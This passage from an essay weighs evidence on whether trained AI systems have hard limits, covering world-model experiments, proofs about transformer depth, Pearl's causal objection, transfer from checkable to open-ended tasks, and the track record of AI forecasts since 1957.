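A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that these are isolated tricks, and that a system trained to predict will not learn how the world that produced its data works. The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which models predicted very well but failed simple tests of understanding.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing that good prediction can be weak evidence of a world model. In its example, players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

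Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of road. They trained transformers on routes between pairs of intersections, written as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

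But if two routes to the same destination reach the same intersection, the same directions should be possible from there on. The model trained on random wandering passed a test of this half the time. The other two passed it 10% and 5% of the time. The researchers drew the map that best fitted the third model's directions, and it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

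The faulty maps mattered when the researchers forced the models to make detours. Without detours, the model trained on routes with traffic gave valid directions for 96% of journeys. This fell to 64% when each turn had a 1% chance of an awkward detour, and to 4% when the chance was 10%. The model trained on random wandering still reached its destination about half the time when three quarters of its turns were detours. The researchers trained all three models with the same method, so much of the difference must come from the data, and random wandering covers streets that an efficient driver would never use.

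*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines the inside of the model trained on random wandering and finds that it does contain a highly accurate map of Manhattan. The model's wrong turns seem to come from how it tracks its position on that map. Drawing a map from its directions could not reveal this, because a model can give impossible turns either when its map is wrong or when it loses track of its position on an accurate one.

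Tests of language models have been revised in a similar way. In 2023, Kim and Schuster described objects being moved between boxes and asked models what each box contained. Models trained purely on text failed entirely, even with 175 billion parameters. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) finds the ability in models with under a billion parameters when the events are told in natural stories. A model's failure on one test may therefore be due to the test rather than a lack of ability. However, *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that language models trained on carefully chosen planning problems only partly learned which actions were possible and what they did.

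### Kepler or Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test in physics. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law covers tides and falling objects. The researchers tested whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

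They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. A model that had found Newton's law should have needed little further training to predict the forces. The best formula was different for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was right. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When they applied the same procedure to a program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law.

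*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to some ordinary design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. It therefore began training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it never fully learned this. Without accurate distances, it could hardly learn a law that depends on them.

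Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so the model learned to cope with its own small errors. It then fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve, and quantities matching Newton's forces appeared inside it. The system was still a transformer trained by gradient descent.

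This is a strong reply to anyone who blames optimisation for the original result. It gives less support to the hope that scale alone will lead predictive models to learn physical laws, since the first model had 20 billion tokens of data and still failed. People also made all three changes knowing what they wanted the model to find, although the changes are general and don't include a formula for gravity.

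### How much fits into a single pass

Some limits on trained systems have been proved. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it produces a token. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, with realistic limits on numerical precision, a single pass through the model can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve.

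Suppose someone repeatedly swaps pairs among five cups and then asks for the final order. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer of fixed depth can answer correctly in one pass for every number of swaps. But a transformer can solve the problem by writing down the new order after each swap, because each step is then easy. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a transformer that can write enough intermediate steps can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer finishes in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

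This limit doesn't come from optimisation, since it would apply just as much if a person had set every parameter by hand. A fact about one way of using a system also may not hold for another. Reasoning models, for example, already write out their steps.

### Pearl's objection

Judea Pearl, who won the 2011 Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, raised a different objection. He told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to curve fitting. He meant that the systems find associations in data, and that associations alone cannot reveal what causes what.

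For example, suppose a survey records whether people take a daily walk and whether they are in good health. In one possible world, half of the people walk, and walking affects health, so that 80% of walkers are healthy, compared with 20% of non-walkers. In another, half of the people are healthy for reasons other than walking, and health affects walking, so that 80% of healthy people walk, compared with 20% of unhealthy people.

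| | Walking improves health | Good health leads to walking |
|---|---|---|
| Walks and is healthy | 40% | 40% |
| Walks and is unhealthy | 10% | 10% |
| Does not walk and is healthy | 10% | 10% |
| Does not walk and is unhealthy | 40% | 40% |
| Healthy if everyone has to walk | 80% | 50% |

The survey can measure only the first four rows, which are identical in the two worlds. A government that made everyone walk would improve the nation's health in the first world but not in the second. No amount of survey data can distinguish the two worlds, and neither can a larger network or better training.

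Pearl's argument is correct, and it applies to every learner, including people. It also identifies a limit that even experiments don't remove. Suppose that in a large trial, half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered on their own. The trial's results would be the same in either case, because nobody can observe one patient both with and without the drug.

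The argument is about the limits of one kind of data, so its force depends on what data a system gets. Language models are trained on text that describes interventions as well as observations, including reports of clinical trials, instructions for repairing engines, and parents' accounts of what happened when they changed a baby's bedtime. Pearl himself said in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News* that language models get round the limit because the people who wrote the text already had causal models of the world.

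One objection, made by Matej Zečević and colleagues in 2023, is that language models may be "causal parrots" that only repeat causal facts they have read. If so, a model should do badly where nobody has yet written down the causes. But a system can also learn how to experiment from records of experiments. In the same year, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent purely by imitation, on records of an expert who ran experiments and used the results. When the agent could act for itself, it used experiments to discover causal links absent from its training.

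Models also act much more than they did in 2018. A coding agent intervenes when it changes a line and reruns the tests, and so does a system that learns a game by trying moves. Such systems can gather the evidence the survey lacks, at least about the things they can change. Pearl's objection remains serious where experiments are slow, expensive or unethical, as in macroeconomics, but human researchers face the same problem there.

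### Is learning to be human-like intractable?

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues make the most sweeping claim about limits. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, and they conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys".

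Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. She must find a program, no longer than a given length, whose behaviour is human-like more often than chance would explain. They argue that if a practical method could always do this, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, it could also solve a family of problems known as NP-hard. Most computer scientists think no practical method exists for those problems.

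A cipher shows how hard it can be to find a program from examples of what it does. Suppose the examples are messages and their encrypted versions. A short program, the cipher with its secret key, encrypts every message correctly. But finding that program from the examples may take longer than the age of the universe, and nothing simpler does better than guessing. If the rules behind human behaviour were as well hidden as a good cipher's key, learning that behaviour from examples would be hopeless.

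Nobody has shown that being built by optimisation limits what a system can do. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that a proof of such intractability relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. The proof shows at most that no method works for every distribution the examples could come from, including some as unhelpful as the cipher. An engineer only has to deal with the distribution that people actually produce, which may have a great deal of structure that learning can use.

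Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They would also have to account for the assumptions built into a particular learning system, because these make some patterns much easier to find than others. A transformer, for instance, can use what it learns about a word in one position when the word appears in another.

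The rebuttal succeeds in showing that the theorem does not rule out learning human-like cognition, but it doesn't show that such learning is feasible. Language models already predict human text far better than chance, which suggests that the real distribution is not like a cipher. But the theorem is about how difficulty grows with size, so success at any particular size can't refute it. The theorem also concerns only imitating people, and a system could be generally intelligent while behaving quite unlike them.

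Recent mathematics does not seem to have settled this dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a separate refutation, whose core algorithm one of its Claude models had found. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. We now know that it takes less, but this can still be far more than polynomial time. In an invented example where the time grew as 2^√n, a problem with 10,000 variables would need about 10³⁰ steps, whereas a method whose time grew as n³ would need 10¹².

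Van Rooij and colleagues' argument requires only the weaker assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems. This assumption is closely related to the open question of whether P equals NP. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not necessarily provide a faster way to learn. Guerzhoy's criticism is about where the examples come from, so even a proof that P and NP differ would not answer it.

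### What the limits apply to

| Claimed limit | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A single pass can take only so many steps | A type of network, when it answers without intermediate steps | Proved, but some examples depend on a conjecture |
| Observations alone cannot settle what causes what | A kind of data, whoever learns from it | Proved |
| Prediction does not guarantee a correct model of the world | Particular combinations of data, design and training objective | Shown by experiment; changes to the data or design have helped |
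| Learning human-like cognition takes an infeasible amount of computation | Some possible sources of examples | Unproven for human behaviour |

None of these limits applies to everything optimisation can build, so "it is only optimisation" does not show that there is a limit to what a system can do. But even if a network could implement an algorithm, training has to find it, and may give the network little incentive to learn it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is why planning appears so late in language models. During pretraining, a model that fails to plan for "an accountant" and predicts "a" still sees the correct "an" before it has to predict the next word, so it is barely penalised for the mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from whatever it wrote, which they expect to put more pressure on it to plan.

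## Whether skill on checkable problems carries over to open-ended ones

Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check answers quickly and reliably, so developers have done much of this training on them. A computer can mark millions of programs or mathematics answers in a day, but nobody can mark millions of business plans, and a single plan may take years to succeed or fail. If the resulting skill doesn't carry over to other tasks, AI systems could prove great theorems and remain poor at much of what people do. We would expect roughly that from Collins's distinction between closed spaces and the rest of science.

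Skill on checkable problems could fail to carry over to open-ended ones in several ways. A model might be unable to apply what it learned on one kind of task to another. It might need so much practice to learn anything new that it could never keep up with a changing world. Or it might transfer its skills and learn quickly but still depend on people to choose its problems. Evidence about one of these failures is often little help in judging the others.

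### What correlated scores show

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found this pattern in 2024 when they compared 591 models on 12 tests, including tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people in 1904 and attributed it to a general mental ability. The pattern alone does not show that language models have such an ability, or that making a model better at mathematics will make it better at everything else.

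Correlations can't support the second half of that conclusion. Suppose that six models have these invented scores.

| Year | Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 2022 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2024 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2024 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 2026 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 2026 | F | 90 | 80 |

The correlation across all six is 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. But in every year, the model that is better at mathematics is the worse writer. The scores rise together only because developers worked on both skills. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a related point about people in 1916. He showed that test scores would correlate even without a general ability if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

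Correlated scores still let us guess how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken. But Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, argues that one skill is a much poorer guide to similar skills in AI than in people. Both can be true, because the correlations compare models with one another, while Mitchell is describing the uneven abilities of a single model. If every model did well on exams and badly on unusually worded questions, the two tests could still rank the models in the same order.

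One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are rather small. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant remarks like this one made several models do much worse. Those models are now old, but it is still hard to interpret a model's test results. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly understand a simple contract, and examiners assume this without testing it. Nobody knows which abilities they can safely assume when a model passes.

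### Training on mathematics alone

A better way to find out whether one skill helps another is to train a model on the first and test it on the second. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, training a pretrained model of 14 billion parameters only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

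| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science questions | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Healthcare exam questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

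Both copies became much better at mathematics. The one that learned by imitation became worse at programming and at following instructions, while the other improved on every test in the table. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference among more than 20 publicly available reasoning models.

They also found that reinforcement learning mainly made words that connect the steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so", more likely, whereas imitation also did this to many words unrelated to the task. This suggests that practising on its own attempts strengthens a model's general reasoning habits and leaves most of its other knowledge unchanged.

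The size of the transfer is harder to judge. Most questions on the planning test offer a fixed choice of answers, so even guessing should score well above the original model's 10.7%. That model was probably failing to answer in the required form, and some of the improvement may come from learning to do so. The average score on the other three reasoning tests outside mathematics rose from 37% to 46% after reinforcement learning. That is a substantial gain from training on mathematics problems alone, but the gain in following instructions was less than one percentage point.

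All these tests also have known correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that skill can carry over from one checkable task to another, which counts against the idea that training produces only isolated tricks. It doesn't show that the skill carries over to tasks with no agreed answer.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning might also add less than it appears to. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem, sometimes over a thousand, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

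Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 0.9 problems on average and the original solves 0.11. With 256 attempts at each, the original solves 1.92 on average and the trained model solves one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the original pretrained models overtook them with many. On one set of problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound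 solution to 24 of them.

By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. Together with the results of Huan and colleagues, this suggests a trade-off in the methods of the time. Imitation could add new skills but damaged old ones. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but it mostly made existing skills more reliable.

However, reliability matters a great deal for open-ended work, where no easy test can pick out the one good answer in 256 attempts. "Already in the model" is also a very loose standard. AlphaGo's policy network contained move 37 by that standard, though it would almost never have played the move without search.

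Later work has also challenged the finding itself. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training on more varied problems let a small model solve some that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning if the problems follow a curriculum, a planned order that usually runs from easy to hard. This is plausible because practice on easier problems may raise a model's chances on harder ones until it solves them often enough to learn from them. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore probably comes from short training runs, not from reinforcement learning in general.

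### Proofs, experiments and forecasts

The most impressive result on a checkable problem came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach but wrote, in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

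*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* describes a proof 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The paper reports that Lean's community certified the proof the next day. A person reading one line a second without a break would have needed 197 days. An argument of that length about economic policy would be useless, because nobody could find out whether it was right.

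People had chosen the problem long ago, and a computer checked whether a solution was correct. Claude still had to find much of the proof, and no one could have given it a list of possible approaches. The proof shows that machines can do extremely original work on a fixed problem, but it is only weak evidence about how well they do work that can't be checked this way.

Choosing experiments is more open-ended than proving a theorem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best of them.

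If an expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts on average, though with only eight tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But if we compare only the final results, the models' performance has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

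Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but they tested only the last two. They also deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback. In their tests, Opus 5.5 showed better judgement than experts about how to reach a target that somebody else had set.

Forecasting is a more useful test of transfer because nobody can check a forecast when it is made. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring but had been 20 points a year before that. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus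 Cup in September. The contest is open to both people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

Developers can train and test forecasting models on past questions, but the feedback is noisy. Even a perfect forecaster who gives events a 70% chance will see three in ten of them fail to happen. The questions also cover politics, economics and many other subjects, and there is no set procedure for answering them. Rapid progress in forecasting therefore counts against the claim that skill is confined to problems whose answers can be checked quickly and with certainty. However, unlike most everyday decisions, forecasting questions still have a fixed set of answers and a rule for deciding which one was correct.

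### Is there a growing chasm?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is improving quickly on verifiable tasks but see "a growing chasm" between these and open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

Kirgis's team gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished AI research papers. The agent's task was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power and internet access. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the result.

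They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the research directions they first proposed were close to the ones the researchers had taken. But they then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never got an acceptance, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

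Unlike in *TasteVal*, the agents had to judge for themselves when to stop and when to start again, because no score showed whether a result was good enough. They did this badly, even though the reviews they had requested contained many of the right criticisms. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about the cause. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they had become locked into an early view.

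The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the experiment, acknowledges that the core team was already known for its position on the subject. The researchers reran one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't fully explain them. Newer models have appeared since, however. The experiment is good evidence of a wide gap, but it can't show that the gap is growing because it took place at one point in time.

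Models also did worse than people in other tests of judgement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models picked the better of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would score 50%, so the model was a little over a third of the way from guessing to human performance.

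In November METR updated its evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their progress on tasks with automatic checks remained exponential.

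In *“Unverifiable” Tasks Won't Stop AI Progress*, Todd (2026) replies that people confuse models being worse at open-ended tasks with models not improving at them. His best example is a benchmark in which models and experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and the models are measured by how close their scores are to the experts'. Models have improved steadily and, if the trend since 2023 continues, will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, but GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

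Some of Todd's other examples are weaker. He includes *TasteVal*, though its tasks are easy to verify by design. He also notes that books with a large share of AI-generated text now bring in about 10% of book revenue, but that may reflect how cheap they are to produce more than how good they are.

Todd and Kapoor et al. could both be right. As an invented example, if ability on verifiable tasks doubled every four months and ability on open-ended tasks every eight, then after two years the first would have grown 64-fold and the second eightfold. Both would have improved greatly, but the ratio between them would also have grown eightfold. Todd thinks research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

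Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods also work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. He thinks finding a more efficient learning algorithm is probably a verifiable task too, so AI systems could remove the difficulty by doing what they already do well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues instead that progress on verifiable tasks will make AI systems cheaper and faster but won't by itself lead to broad self-improvement. A better algorithm is easy to recognise if it lowers the error on a known test, but harder if its advantage is better judgement, because that requires a good test of judgement.

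So far, skill has transferred beyond the tasks used in training, including to some tasks with slow and uncertain feedback. This transfer comes later and is weaker when the model has to evaluate its own work.

### Learning from little experience

A model could do well on many kinds of task simply because its training covered them all. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up skills it doesn't yet have. In March 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation he co-founded, released a test of this called ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to work out the rules and what counts as winning. The score depends both on whether the player wins and on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

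At the launch, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mowshowitz also quotes results from ARC Prize in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

This is a serious problem for the view that trained systems can only work with rules and goals that people have spelled out. The games have fixed rules and goals, but the models had to find them. A sceptic can reply that a game is still a checkable task. Developers can build thousands of similar games and train models on them by reinforcement learning, so the models may have become good at this sort of puzzle without becoming good at learning in general. The 30-point gap between Astra's two results also shows how much the software around a model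 can contribute. The best way to decide between these explanations would be to give models a new kind of test before developers had time to train them for it.

AI compares much less favourably with children. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports that toddlers begin to speak in sentences after hearing around 10 to 30 million words. The source is an interview that Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, gave to *MIT Technology Review*, rather than a new experiment. Frank said that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words would be "a nonsense generator".

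Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 375,000 times as much as 30 million words. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, though. Llama 3 also learned to program and to answer questions about law and medicine, which no toddler can do. But a toddler can see and touch the things people are talking about, and has a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

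A fairer comparison trains models on about as much language as a child hears. In the BabyLM Challenge of 2023, research teams trained models on at most 100 million words, roughly the most that a child hears by early adolescence. On the organisers' tests of grammar and comprehension, the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. N + 1's *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (2026) describes a network trained on recordings of the speech around infants during their first thousand days. Its vocabulary grew at a rate similar to real children's. Models can therefore learn some parts of language from much less data than developers normally use, though neither result comes close to a child's ability to hold a conversation.

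Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks models have a basic weakness. They "generalize dramatically worse than people", he said in a remark quoted by The Yale Review. The evidence from children supports him on learning from scratch, but ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a model can learn some new skills quickly once trained. An adult who learns a new game also draws on decades of experience, so learning quickly after training is probably closer to what most jobs require. For general intelligence, it may not matter much that the training was wasteful if the resulting model can learn from a reasonable amount of experience and keep what it has learned.

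### Choosing the question

Sceptics care most about whether a machine can find a problem worth solving, which is also the hardest ability to test. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each proposal needed an important question and a convincing way to answer it. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of well-known papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which.

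Graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all leading models released since January 2026 beat him on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which events happen to separate people or places into comparable groups. But the graders mostly found the models' questions less valuable than his.

The human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were good, so this result is weak evidence about the quality of the models' questions. It does look like the pattern sceptics would expect, with machines better at answering a question than at choosing one. But Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question in political science may be too vague an idea for an AI to aim at, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it.

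*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well proposals by AI agents match papers that people published in 2026, rather than using graders. The agents read earlier papers in four areas of computing, such as code generation, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They were reasonably good at finding the general directions a field would take, but much worse at finding the specific approaches researchers pursued.

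That fits the experience of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents also started in sensible directions and went wrong in the details. But matching what people do next is an odd standard for originality, because a model that proposed a better idea than anyone in the field would score badly, as would one that proposed a terrible idea.

The evidence that models are poor at choosing problems is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are poor at judging their own results. METR's finding is the most direct evidence about choosing problems, because its staff knew what they needed and found none of the model-designed tests useful. But designing a test for someone else's purposes is only one way of setting a problem. A more convincing measure would be whether specialists choose to spend their own time on questions generated by models. The data would take years to collect, which would also make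 it very hard for developers to train models on them.

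## What each view predicted, and what happened

People on every side of this dispute have made forecasts, some of them nearly 70 years ago. Many are specific enough to check against what happened.

### Simon's forecasts

In November 1957 Herbert Simon made four forecasts for the following ten years, which Dreyfus quotes.

| Forecast for 1967 | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | 30 years |
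| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1933 | 29 years |
| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | From the 1980s David Cope's program EMI wrote pieces in the style of Bach and Chopin that some listeners took for originals | 20 years or more; critics disagree |
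| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | Many psychologists use computer models, but most theories do not take this form | Still unmet |

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match, though it never held the title. It had lost a six-game match to him by 4 to 2 fifteen months earlier.

Simon had mostly picked tasks that computers could eventually do, but chess and mathematics took about four times as long as he expected. Others made shorter-term predictions that were less accurate. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems, thought hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but it took more than fifty.

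Simon also expected these successes to lead to broader abilities. In 1957 he said that in "a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people had. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Deep Blue won twelve years after that deadline, and it could only play chess.

### Hofstadter and Deep Blue

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a different mistake about chess. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he predicted that any program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, refuted this when it beat the world champion in 1997. Its win supports the sceptics, because it showed that a task that had seemed to require general intelligence did not. It also shows the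 risk of treating any single hard task as the sign of general intelligence, which sceptics have done as often as optimists.

In 1996, when Deep Blue first won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. In 2018 he was still calling machine translation shallow. Language models then changed his view of AI as a whole. In a 2023 interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he described the collapse of some of his core beliefs as traumatic and said he expected AI to eclipse people soon. His two reactions are consistent. He responded to Deep Blue by thinking less of chess, but language models could do so many things that the same response would have meant thinking less of nearly everything.

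### What sceptics thought machines could not do

Dreyfus's 1965 division of intelligent activity into four classes came with enough examples to score.

| Class | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict on digital computers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Memory games, mazes solved by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Suitable | Correct |
| Simple formal | Nim, checkers, proofs that a fixed procedure can find, reading typed pages | Suitable | Correct |
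| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs that no fixed procedure can be sure of finding, complex patterns in noise | Suitable to "only a small extent" | Wrong: chess in 1997, Go in 2016, the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |
| Non-formal | Riddles, problems that need insight, translation that depends on context, varied and distorted shapes | "Totally intractable" | Wrong about translation and shapes by about 2020; people still dispute the most open-ended cases |

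Dreyfus was right about everything he thought computers could do, but mostly wrong about what he thought they couldn't. He had added that progress on the harder classes of task would need a different sort of computer, and he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who imagined a machine whose individual components had no easily described function. This describes a neural network fairly well. Dreyfus's mistake was to think that a digital computer could not act as one. He and his brother Stuart had noticed the possibility by 1988. Their paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* discusses simulating neural networks on digital computers and argues that researchers had abandoned neural networks too early.

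In 1965, Dreyfus made a more modest forecast, that a chess player who could zero in on a promising area and then have a machine count out the moves would be a formidable opponent. This came true in tournaments in the 2000s, when people working with computers beat strong programs playing alone, until the programs became so good that people had little to add.

Optimists about AI made one of the worst forecasts about neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had attacked Dreyfus for his pessimism, published a book about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. They proved that single-layer networks could not do certain simple tasks, such as telling whether a number of points was odd or even, without becoming absurdly large. They also gave an "intuitive judgment" that adding more layers would be "sterile". Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that almost everyone in AI took this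 to be the end of neural networks, yet every large language model is a network with many layers. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, had been too optimistic in 1959, when he announced that it was the first machine capable of original ideas.

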